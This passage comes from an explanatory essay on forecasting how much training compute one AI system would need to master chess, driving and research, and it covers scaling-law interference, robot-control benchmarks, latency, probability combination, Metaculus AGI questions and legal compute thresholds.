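| Training compute | Largest of the three | Sum, plus the choosing part |
| Stored parameters | Largest of the three | Sum, plus the choosing part |
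| Parameters in use at one time | Largest of the three | Largest of the three, plus the choosing part |
| Compute for one decision | Minimum for that task | Minimum for that task, plus the choosing part |

AlphaZero's network and the largest planning model in Waymo's study together have about 146 million parameters. Adding both to a model the size of Beam would increase its stored parameters by 0.03 per cent. If the system had to drive and do research at the same time, the operations per second for the two tasks would also have to be added.

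Each row is a separate limit. The specialists that take the least training may not be the smallest, so there may be no single bundle that reaches all four upper limits.

An ordinary network trained under the strict rule uses far more compute per decision than a bundle, because it uses all its parameters every time it runs. Even to check a car's mirror, it would run the parameters that store its knowledge of organic chemistry. A mixture of experts avoids some of this extra compute.

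### Whether skills share capacity or compete for it

The upper limit is also less certain under the strict rule. Training one network on all three skills could take more compute than training three networks if the skills compete for the same parameters, or less if learning one skill helps with the others.

DeepMind showed in 2022 that one network could have many skills. Its Gato model used the same weights for 604 tasks, including playing video games, holding conversations and moving a robot arm, though it was better than people at only some of them. DeepMind kept Gato to about 1.2 billion parameters, partly so that it could control the arm in real time.

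A year later, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues measured how different kinds of data affect each other. They compared a model trained on two kinds of data, such as speech and text, with two separate models that had each seen the same amount of their own kind. They called it competition when the joint model did worse and synergy when it did better. They predicted from fitted curves that synergy would replace competition at a large enough scale, and they trained a model on speech and text that crossed this "competition barrier".

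Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, give a more detailed account. They ran 268 experiments on text, images and sound, using mixture-of-experts models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. In their formula, a network with N parameters has an effective size for one kind of data of

N × e^(c × (1 − h))

where h is that kind's share of the training data. If c is negative, the other data takes capacity away.

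Suppose, for illustration, that c is −1 and that the formula also applies to skills. If research material makes up 90 per cent of the training data, the effective size for research is e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent, of the full network. About 11 per cent more parameters would offset the loss. If chess makes up 1 per cent of the data, its effective size is 37 per cent of the network. In a network with 500 billion parameters, that is still thousands of times larger than AlphaZero's network. On these assumptions, one network has ample capacity for chess, and including it reduces the capacity for research only modestly.

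The experiments also showed that interference can be mostly one-way. Images seriously disrupted the learning of sound, but sound hardly affected text or images. The loss from shared capacity shrinks as models grow, which agrees with the earlier work on the competition barrier.

The order of training matters too. When Khandelwal and colleagues continued training a text-only model on data that was four-fifths images and sound, its error on text jumped and did not settle. When the data was four-fifths text, the error stayed close to the prediction. A developer who added driving to a finished research model might therefore have to keep training it on research material, which takes more compute.

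Synergy can depend on the kind of data as well as the amount. In one experiment in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026), small networks received a picture of one digit and a recording of another, and had to give the last digit of their sum. Either digit alone is useless for this. The networks made no progress with fewer than about 2,900 matched pairs, and extra unmatched pictures or recordings never helped. Separate collections of chess games, traffic recordings and scientific papers might also produce no synergy. But the forecast doesn't require any task that combines the three, so a lack of synergy would only remove a possible reduction in compute.

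### Combinations of skills

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal give a more optimistic argument in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They treat each piece of text as drawing on several basic skills, picked at random from a long list. If the list has 1,000 skills, there are about 8 × 10¹² possible combinations of five. Beam's training text would make 2.4 × 10¹¹ passages of 100 tokens. Even if every passage used a different combination, training would cover only 3 per cent of the combinations. A model that can handle most combinations must therefore have learned to combine skills in ways it has never seen.

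Arora and Goyal then ask how much larger a model has to be to do this. If a model fails at any single skill with a small probability e, it fails at a task that needs k skills with a probability of at most k × e. A larger model with an e that is k times smaller is therefore about as reliable on combinations of k skills as the smaller model is on single skills. This is only the intuition for their result, which they prove using random graphs that link skills to pieces of text.

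A later experiment supports part of this picture. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on short texts that combined two or three language skills. The models became better at writing texts that combined four or five.

The theory assumes that lower prediction error brings proportionally fewer mistakes in understanding, and that skills mix at random in the text. The second assumption fails for this forecast, because text contains very little steering and braking, and few papers require a chess move. So the theory makes it plausible that a model can combine the skills in its training data, but gives no reason to expect that learning to do research also teaches it to drive. Early AI researchers made a similar mistake about chess. Boaz Barak recalls in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* that they expected any program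 that could become world champion to be generally intelligent.

### Language models that control robots

Robot control provides more direct evidence about driving, since both involve moving a machine in response to what its sensors detect. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that in tests Anthropic published in July 2026, its best general model at controlling a robot arm, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time, while a specialist model scored 86 per cent. General models soon improved. The same source reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded in placing a block in a bowl 5 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded 95 per cent of the time. By late November, general language models held the top two places in the robot-control index used in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead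 of every specialist.

Such rankings average over very different tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, by doing very well where knowledge helped, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. It struggled with precise movements, while the best specialists had the opposite strengths and weaknesses, as Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains. Another model might have ranked first if the set had included a couple more precision tasks.

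Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a harder test from November. Nine models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

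All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together got five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. An average of 61 per cent is little use for forecasting a system that needs every ability at once, because a zero on one task fails the whole test.

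The same problem appears when a job has several steps. In Robots' Last Exam, another November test, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 short tasks. But it finished only 5 of 16 full workflows with free-moving grippers, and none of the nine models finished any workflow with a simulated robot body, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*.

These results provide little evidence about the strict rule. Laurente-Ticong points out in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the models in the humanoid test worked through code they wrote, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. So most of the evidence that one model can both do research and control a machine comes from systems that would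 qualify only under the tool rule or the bundle rule.

### A large model in a moving car

A model that drives a car must respond in real time. In September, an enthusiast had GPT-6 Astra complete the video game Portal, pausing the game while the model processed each step. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the pauses stretched about two hours of play to 24. The model made 3,336 calls to the game and took about 24 seconds per call. A car moving at 12.5 miles per hour travels about 130 metres in that time.

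Much of this delay comes from long reasoning, which a driving model could mostly skip. A large network would still be slow because it has to read all its active parameters from memory for every token it generates. At one byte each, 100 billion parameters take up 10¹¹ bytes. The RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes a second, which allows ten tokens a second. The arithmetic for those ten tokens takes only 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 2 per cent of the capacity of a 10¹⁴ FLOP/s computer. Someone who counted only FLOP would conclude that the model could easily drive the car, when it might manage only one token for each new plan.

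Robot makers have dealt with this by using smaller networks. Google's RT-2, from 2023, had up to 55 billion parameters, ran on four chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second. π0, a later specialist robot model, has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to plan one second of movement. The largest robot models in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while estimates for GPT-6 Astra are in the trillions.

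The large model could run in a data centre and send its commands to the car. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on an MIT website, lists slow internet connections and the models' slow thinking among the causes of delay, but expects researchers to overcome both. Understanding Robots quotes two PhD students. Chong Zhang thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement, while Zeyu Shen expects robots to keep a small model on board in case the connection fails. GPT-6 Astra has already driven a car around a parking lot, where a car can usually stop and wait, but stopping in moving traffic is dangerous.

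Better software around the model can remove part of the delay. When the robot-testing group Robocurve let GPT-6 Astra send several commands at once and adjust the robot's speed, the median time to stand three bottles upright fell from 16.6 to 4 minutes, and the success rate rose from five in ten to ten in ten.

A mixture of experts might satisfy the strict rule and still be fast enough if driving used only a few billion of its parameters. But the car would need enough memory for trillions of parameters, most of which it would never use for driving. If it stored only the parameters used for driving, it would be running a specialist model, and the system would effectively be a bundle.

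Safety also adds to the compute required. Barak argues that the last few per cent of reliability take especially large amounts of compute, because reducing errors by a factor of k multiplies the compute by k^a, with a above 1. Suppose that a is 1.5 and that learning research doubles a network's rate of dangerous driving errors. Restoring the original rate would take 2.8 times the compute. A bundle would avoid this problem, because its driving network learns nothing else. With a single network, the developer might have to scale up the whole network, from 3 × 10²⁷ to 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the strict rule, the requirement can therefore exceed the sum of the three separate minima.

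### Combining the probabilities

So far each ability has had a single figure, but a forecaster has a range of possible values for each. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that driving needs at most c FLOP, and the same chance that research does. If the two are independent, the chance that both need at most c is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. If they are fully dependent, so that one needs at most c exactly when the other does, the chance is 50 per cent.

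Most cases lie in between. If the uncertainty about each ability follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the two curves vary together in the usual way, and their correlation is ρ, the chance that both fall below their medians is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

If the correlation is 0.5, the probability is one in three. The correlation is likely to be positive, because better chips or training methods would help with both tasks, and an error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress would affect both estimates.

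Dependence also affects the median of the combined forecast. If three abilities each have a median of 10²⁶ FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the median for the most demanding of the three is about 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP when they are independent and 10²⁶ FLOP when they are fully dependent. The median is higher under independence because there are three separate chances of a high value. Dependence hardly matters when one ability is almost certain to need far more compute than the others, as research probably does.

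Multiplication becomes riskier as the number of steps grows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, split the arrival of AI that could do almost any valuable job for $25 an hour or less into ten events. These range from finding the algorithms and building good robots to escaping a war that halts chip production. They are also the forecasters who put the human brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Their probabilities are

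0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 per cent. Ten events with a probability of 80 per cent each would still give only 11 per cent. Small errors also build up. If every factor is one-fifth lower than it should be, the product is more than nine times too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a product of ten probabilities is nearly always small. They defend theirs by saying that they describe the events broadly, without tying them to a particular kind of algorithm, so that they don't overlook other routes to the same result. They also estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier events have already happened. For example, they assume that a world close to such AI would build chip factories much faster than today's, but would also face a greater risk of war.

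These are the right safeguards, and the result doesn't depend on any single number. The lowest factor, 16 per cent for the cost of running the AI, relies partly on the high brain estimate, but raising it to 60 per cent would lift the total only to 1.5 per cent. The safeguards are weaker against an error that affects every factor. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58 per cent, and a mean of 79 per cent would give a total of 10 per cent. People find it hard to imagine fully that nine unlikely things have already happened, and if they don't, all their later estimates will be too low.

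Chess, driving and research are all necessary by definition, so there are only three factors, but conditioning each on the others is still difficult. If a system trained with c FLOP can do expert research, better methods have probably reduced the compute needed for driving too, and under the tool rule the system can write its own chess engine. A forecaster might then give research a 50 per cent chance of needing at most c FLOP, driving 95 per cent given research, and chess 99 per cent given both, for a combined probability of 47 per cent. Under the strict rule, the same forecaster might lower driving to 60 per cent because of the delay and the risk of interference, and chess to 90 per cent because no language model has yet played at a superhuman level without an engine. The combined probability would fall to 27 per cent, with the estimate for research unchanged.

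## Writing the forecast down and checking it later

A written forecast has to specify the test, what counts as one system and which compute to count before anyone knows the result. The estimates so far changed by orders of magnitude depending on these choices, so without them, people who agreed on a forecast could later disagree about whether it came true. The table shows one possible set of choices.

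| Part of the forecast | Choice |
|---|---|
| Chess | Scores more than half the points against the best living player, at about three minutes per move |
| Driving | Has fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than the average driver on the same city streets |
| Research | Over several months, produces work that specialists rate at least as highly as a good professional's, without knowing who did it |
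| One system | The tool rule: one network, which may write programs or call public ones |
| Compute | All training FLOP, including reinforcement learning and any starting or parent model, but not failed experiments or public tools |
| Methods | Those publicly known on a stated date |
| Confidence | A probability, or a distribution over powers of ten |
| Judges | Three named specialists, and a named group to estimate any compute the developer keeps secret |

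The forecast should state whether its deadline applies to the end of training or the end of testing, because testing can be slow. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a system would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in under a month, but a new system with a few hundred cars could take a year or more.

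### Three illustrations

The numbers in these three forecasts only illustrate the wording. They are not predictions.

> **Illustration 1 (a dated event)** There is a 32 per cent probability that a system trained with under 10²⁸ FLOP will have passed all three tests by the end of 2028.

> Illustration 2, a distribution. With the methods publicly known in December 2026, the least training compute that would be enough to pass all three tests is:
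>
> | FLOP | Probability |
> |---|---|
> | Under 10²⁷ | 9% |
> | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | 16% |
> | 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ | 25% |
> | 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ | 25% |
> | 10³⁰ to 10³¹ | 16% |
> | Over 10³¹, or no amount is enough | 9% |

> Illustration 3 uses a threshold that falls by a factor of six each year. There is a 90 per cent probability that, from 2027 to 2031, no system will pass all three tests with less training compute than 10²⁷ / 6^(year − 2026) FLOP.

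The distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10²⁹ FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The falling threshold starts at 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027 and reaches 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2031, which is less than half of GPT-3's training compute.

The distribution is a forecast of the minimum compute needed with known methods. The dated event also requires someone to build the system, which may not happen even if 10²⁸ FLOP is enough. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028, and a developer with that much compute has little reason to stay under 10²⁸ FLOP.

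### Which input matters most

The 32 per cent in the dated forecast comes from a short formula:

P = b × Φ((log X − M + t × log g) / s)

X is the compute limit (10²⁸ FLOP), M is the centre of the distribution in powers of ten (29), and s is its standard deviation (1.5). The requirement falls by a factor g each year for t years, here sixfold for two years. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point, measured in standard deviations from the centre. With these values Φ is 64 per cent, which is the chance that 10²⁸ FLOP will be enough by the end of 2028. The chance that someone then builds such a system, has it tested and lets outsiders learn roughly how much compute it took is b. Here b is 50 per cent, which is a guess.

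The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Original value | Changed to | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁷ or 10²⁹ | 19% or 43% |
| Annual fall in the requirement | 6-fold | 3-fold or 9-fold | 24% or 36% |
| Research test | Centre at 10²⁹ FLOP | A harder test, 10³⁰, or open theorems, 3 × 10²⁷ | 19% or 46% |
| One system | Tool rule | Strict rule | 19% |
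| Costs counted | As above | Three times as much compute for the same system | 26% |
| Someone builds, tests and reports it | 50% | 20% or 80% | 13% or 52% |

The row for the strict rule uses the earlier example in which the rule cut the combined probability from 47 to 27 per cent. The ranges are rough, and widening the range for any input would make that input look more important. Even so, the rate of algorithmic progress matters less over two years than the choice of research test. Whether anyone builds and reports such a system matters most, and that depends as much on companies' plans and secrecy as on computation.

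### What experience can settle

A single success using X FLOP or less permanently confirms the claim that the minimum is at most X. If no system succeeds with 10²⁸ FLOP or less by the end of 2028, the forecast that one would do so by then was wrong, but that much compute may still have been enough.

The falling threshold is the opposite kind of claim, "at least X". A single system that passes the tests with less compute than the threshold would refute it, but no number of years without such a system can prove it. The claim would hold even if no system passed the tests at all.

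Failure to find a system that needs less compute is still some evidence that none is possible. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the minimum is below some threshold, and that if it is, someone has a 30 per cent chance of showing this within five years. If nobody does, the probability that the minimum is above the threshold rises only from 50 to 59 per cent. If many teams were competing to pass the tests with less compute, the chance of discovery might be 90 per cent, and five years without success would raise the probability to 91 per cent. A public contest like the NanoGPT speedrun, with a fixed target and a reward for using less compute, would therefore make "at least" forecasts much easier to assess.

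The distribution is the hardest of the three to check, because it fixes the methods at December 2026 and developers will keep improving theirs. If a system using only those methods passed with 10²⁸ FLOP, every row above 10²⁸ would drop out, leaving 36 per cent for "under 10²⁷" and 64 per cent for 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. No experiment could rule out the lowest rows in the same way. If the first success used methods from 2029, someone would have to repeat the training with the old methods, at enormous cost, or convert the figure using an uncertain rate of algorithmic progress.

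*Long list of AI questions* separates questions that suit a forecasting tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort, though the boundary is fairly arbitrary. The distribution probably belongs in the second group. Its condition about methods may also be a problem for AI forecasters. They now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but they did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions about a year ago.

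### Scoring when compute is secret

A common way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The dated forecast, at 32 per cent, would score 0.46 if the event happened and 0.10 if it didn't. A forecast of 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way.

Scoring forecasts works well when the results are public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts with benchmark results. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 88 per cent, and the best result was 80.9 per cent. On RE-Bench, which tests open-ended machine-learning work, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Scoring works less well for forecasts of training compute, because the figures for the strongest models are not public.

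Suppose a system passes all three tests in 2028 and the named group estimates that training took 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a standard error of a factor of two. There is then a 28 per cent chance that the true figure was under the limit of 10²⁸. The judges could declare the forecast wrong because the best estimate is over the limit, but this would hide how close the case was. They could instead weight the two possible scores by their probabilities:

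0.28 × 0.46 + 0.72 × 0.10 ≈ 0.20

A developer could also give the exact figure to an auditor, who would settle the forecast by announcing only whether the figure was under the limit.

Cancelling the forecast whenever the compute is secret would be worse. The remaining forecasts would mostly be about open models, which tend to be smaller, so successes with little compute would be over-represented.

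Forecasters should fix the scoring rule in advance, whichever one they choose. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* warns that once the results are known, people can usually find a scoring method that favours the outcome they prefer. It also warns against treating related questions as independent. A forecaster who did well on all three illustrations might have been right only about how fast research ability improves, which affects all of them.

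Each part of a forecast that can be checked should also get its own score. For example, the growth rates in Cotra's forecast could be checked after six years, even though its compute requirements couldn't.

### A public question that joins several abilities

The forecasting site Metaculus has a well-known question of this kind. In January 2020, a member called Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when one system would meet four conditions. The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires the system to:

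- pass a Turing test hard enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which programs tried to pass as human
- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
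- explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

The system also has to be "unified", so that it can, for instance, explain its answers or describe what it sees in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialist programs, but it tests only behaviour. Such a collection might pass if its language model had access to what the game-playing program was doing, and a single network that plays well but can't describe its play would fail.

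The community's median forecast has changed a lot. The table's figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

| Date of forecast | Median date for the system |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| 2022 | October 2042 |
| 2023 | January 2026 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the median moved forward by almost 17 years. The predicted date of January 2026 then passed with the question still open. In June 2026, the middle half of the Metaculus distribution ran from November 2026 to March 2032. A later Metaculus forecast, from about 1,800 people, narrowed that range to between September 2026 and November 2029.

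It is hard to tell how much of this movement reflects the four tests. The title originally referred to "artificial general intelligence" and now refers to a "weakly general" system, so some people may be forecasting their own idea of general intelligence and paying little attention to the conditions.

The Turing test has caused the most trouble. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a 2023 LessWrong post, the Loebner Prize held its last contest with judges in 2018, changed its format in 2019 and then ended. The 2018 final had four judges and four rounds. In each round, every judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because the judges can look for a weak point and keep pressing on it. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner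 Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous".

A system can also fail a Turing test by being too good. Giving a judge the exact population of Norway, for example, doesn't sound human. A judge could also ask for something dangerous and recognise a commercial model by its refusal. So a system could meet the other three conditions, and be extremely useful, for years before anyone trained one to pass as a person. The research test in the illustrations avoids this problem because the specialists rate only the work, not whether a person did it.

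The SAT condition, like a compute limit, is hard for outsiders to check because it depends on what went into training. They can't count the SAT exams in a commercial model's training data. Metaculus lets a credible statement from the developer settle the question. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote.

Relying on experts alone causes other disputes. A play-money market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, replaced the conditions with agreement among "industry experts". One trader refused to bet, saying that such experts are biased. Another bet against it because of the video game and the "unified" rule, although the market's rules mentioned neither. It is better to keep the exact tests and let a panel replace any that are no longer available. The panel's instructions should include the purpose of each test,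 so that a replacement measures the same ability.

Metaculus also has a harder question, which is closer to a forecast about chess, driving and research because it includes control of a machine. According to Longterm Wiki, it combines a two-hour Turing test, in which the judges can send images and audio, with general robotic ability. The median forecast moved from February 2033 to November 2030 during 2026. Neither question limits compute, so even a clear result would give only an upper bound on the compute the tests require.

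### Compute thresholds in law

Legal thresholds are the closest thing to a minimum-compute forecast in practical use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

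Proposals for international treaties vary more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the limits from four proposals published in 2025. They are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) and proposals by Aaron Scher and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
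|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10²⁵ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The highest ban threshold is 1,000 times the lowest. AlphaZero's chess training, at about 10²² FLOP, would roughly reach the lowest monitoring level. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, is over the lowest ban threshold, and Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is under the highest. Miotti and colleagues also limit the speed of a computing cluster to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At that speed, training would take more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed limit would stop most developers before the ban did.

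### Hooker's objection and the case for a first filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that training-compute thresholds are a poor guide to either capability or risk. She points out that none of the policies that set them explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP instead of a larger or smaller number. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones, and a training total leaves out any gains from extra inference compute. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but these problems appear far below either threshold. Hooker also warns that developers will exploit any vagueness in how FLOP are counted.

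Her examples compare parameter counts, which overstates the difference in FLOP. Llama-3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B with about 22 times fewer parameters. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so by the 6 × P × D formula it used only about five times less compute. That is still a large gap for models released less than a year apart, and it supports her main point that a fixed number soon goes out of date.

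Two months earlier, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended thresholds on more modest grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk and propose it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models then help decide what the developer must do. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can verify it. On this view, setting a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP does not imply that any dangerous ability requires that much compute, or that a model just below the threshold is safe.

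More recent proposals use compute in a similar way. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) treat it as a coarse measure that can only move a model into a more tightly controlled group. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, would carry more weight for the most capable models.

### Should a threshold rise or fall?

Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of newly released models, and an index that combines several measures of risk. A percentile keeps the number of models under scrutiny manageable, but the threshold rises as models grow, while the compute needed for any fixed ability falls. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and the requirement falls sixfold, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 24 each year. A threshold therefore has to rise to single out the year's strongest models,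 but it has to fall to catch every model with a particular ability.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to test models on a broad set of tasks and change the compute threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models used. This resembles the falling threshold in the third illustration, except that the panel would measure how fast the threshold should fall instead of assuming a rate. The panel would still miss an unpublished method that needs less compute.

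In Europe, the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The European Commission can change the figure without a new law. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, although experts and EU governments had urged an update and tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. The largest training runs of late 2026 probably use about 300 times that much compute.

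The argument for a first filter holds for a rule like the EU's, because an unnecessary check does little harm and regulators can examine other models too. It is weaker for a treaty that bans training above a limit to prevent a dangerous ability, because the ban depends on a lower bound on the compute that ability requires, which nobody can prove.

A falling compute requirement also makes any ban harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. At 40 per cent utilisation, a hidden site with 1,000 chips would take about 80 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, but less than ten months for 10²⁵. If the requirement fell sixfold a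 year, it would drop from 10²⁷ to 10²⁵ FLOP in about two and a half years.
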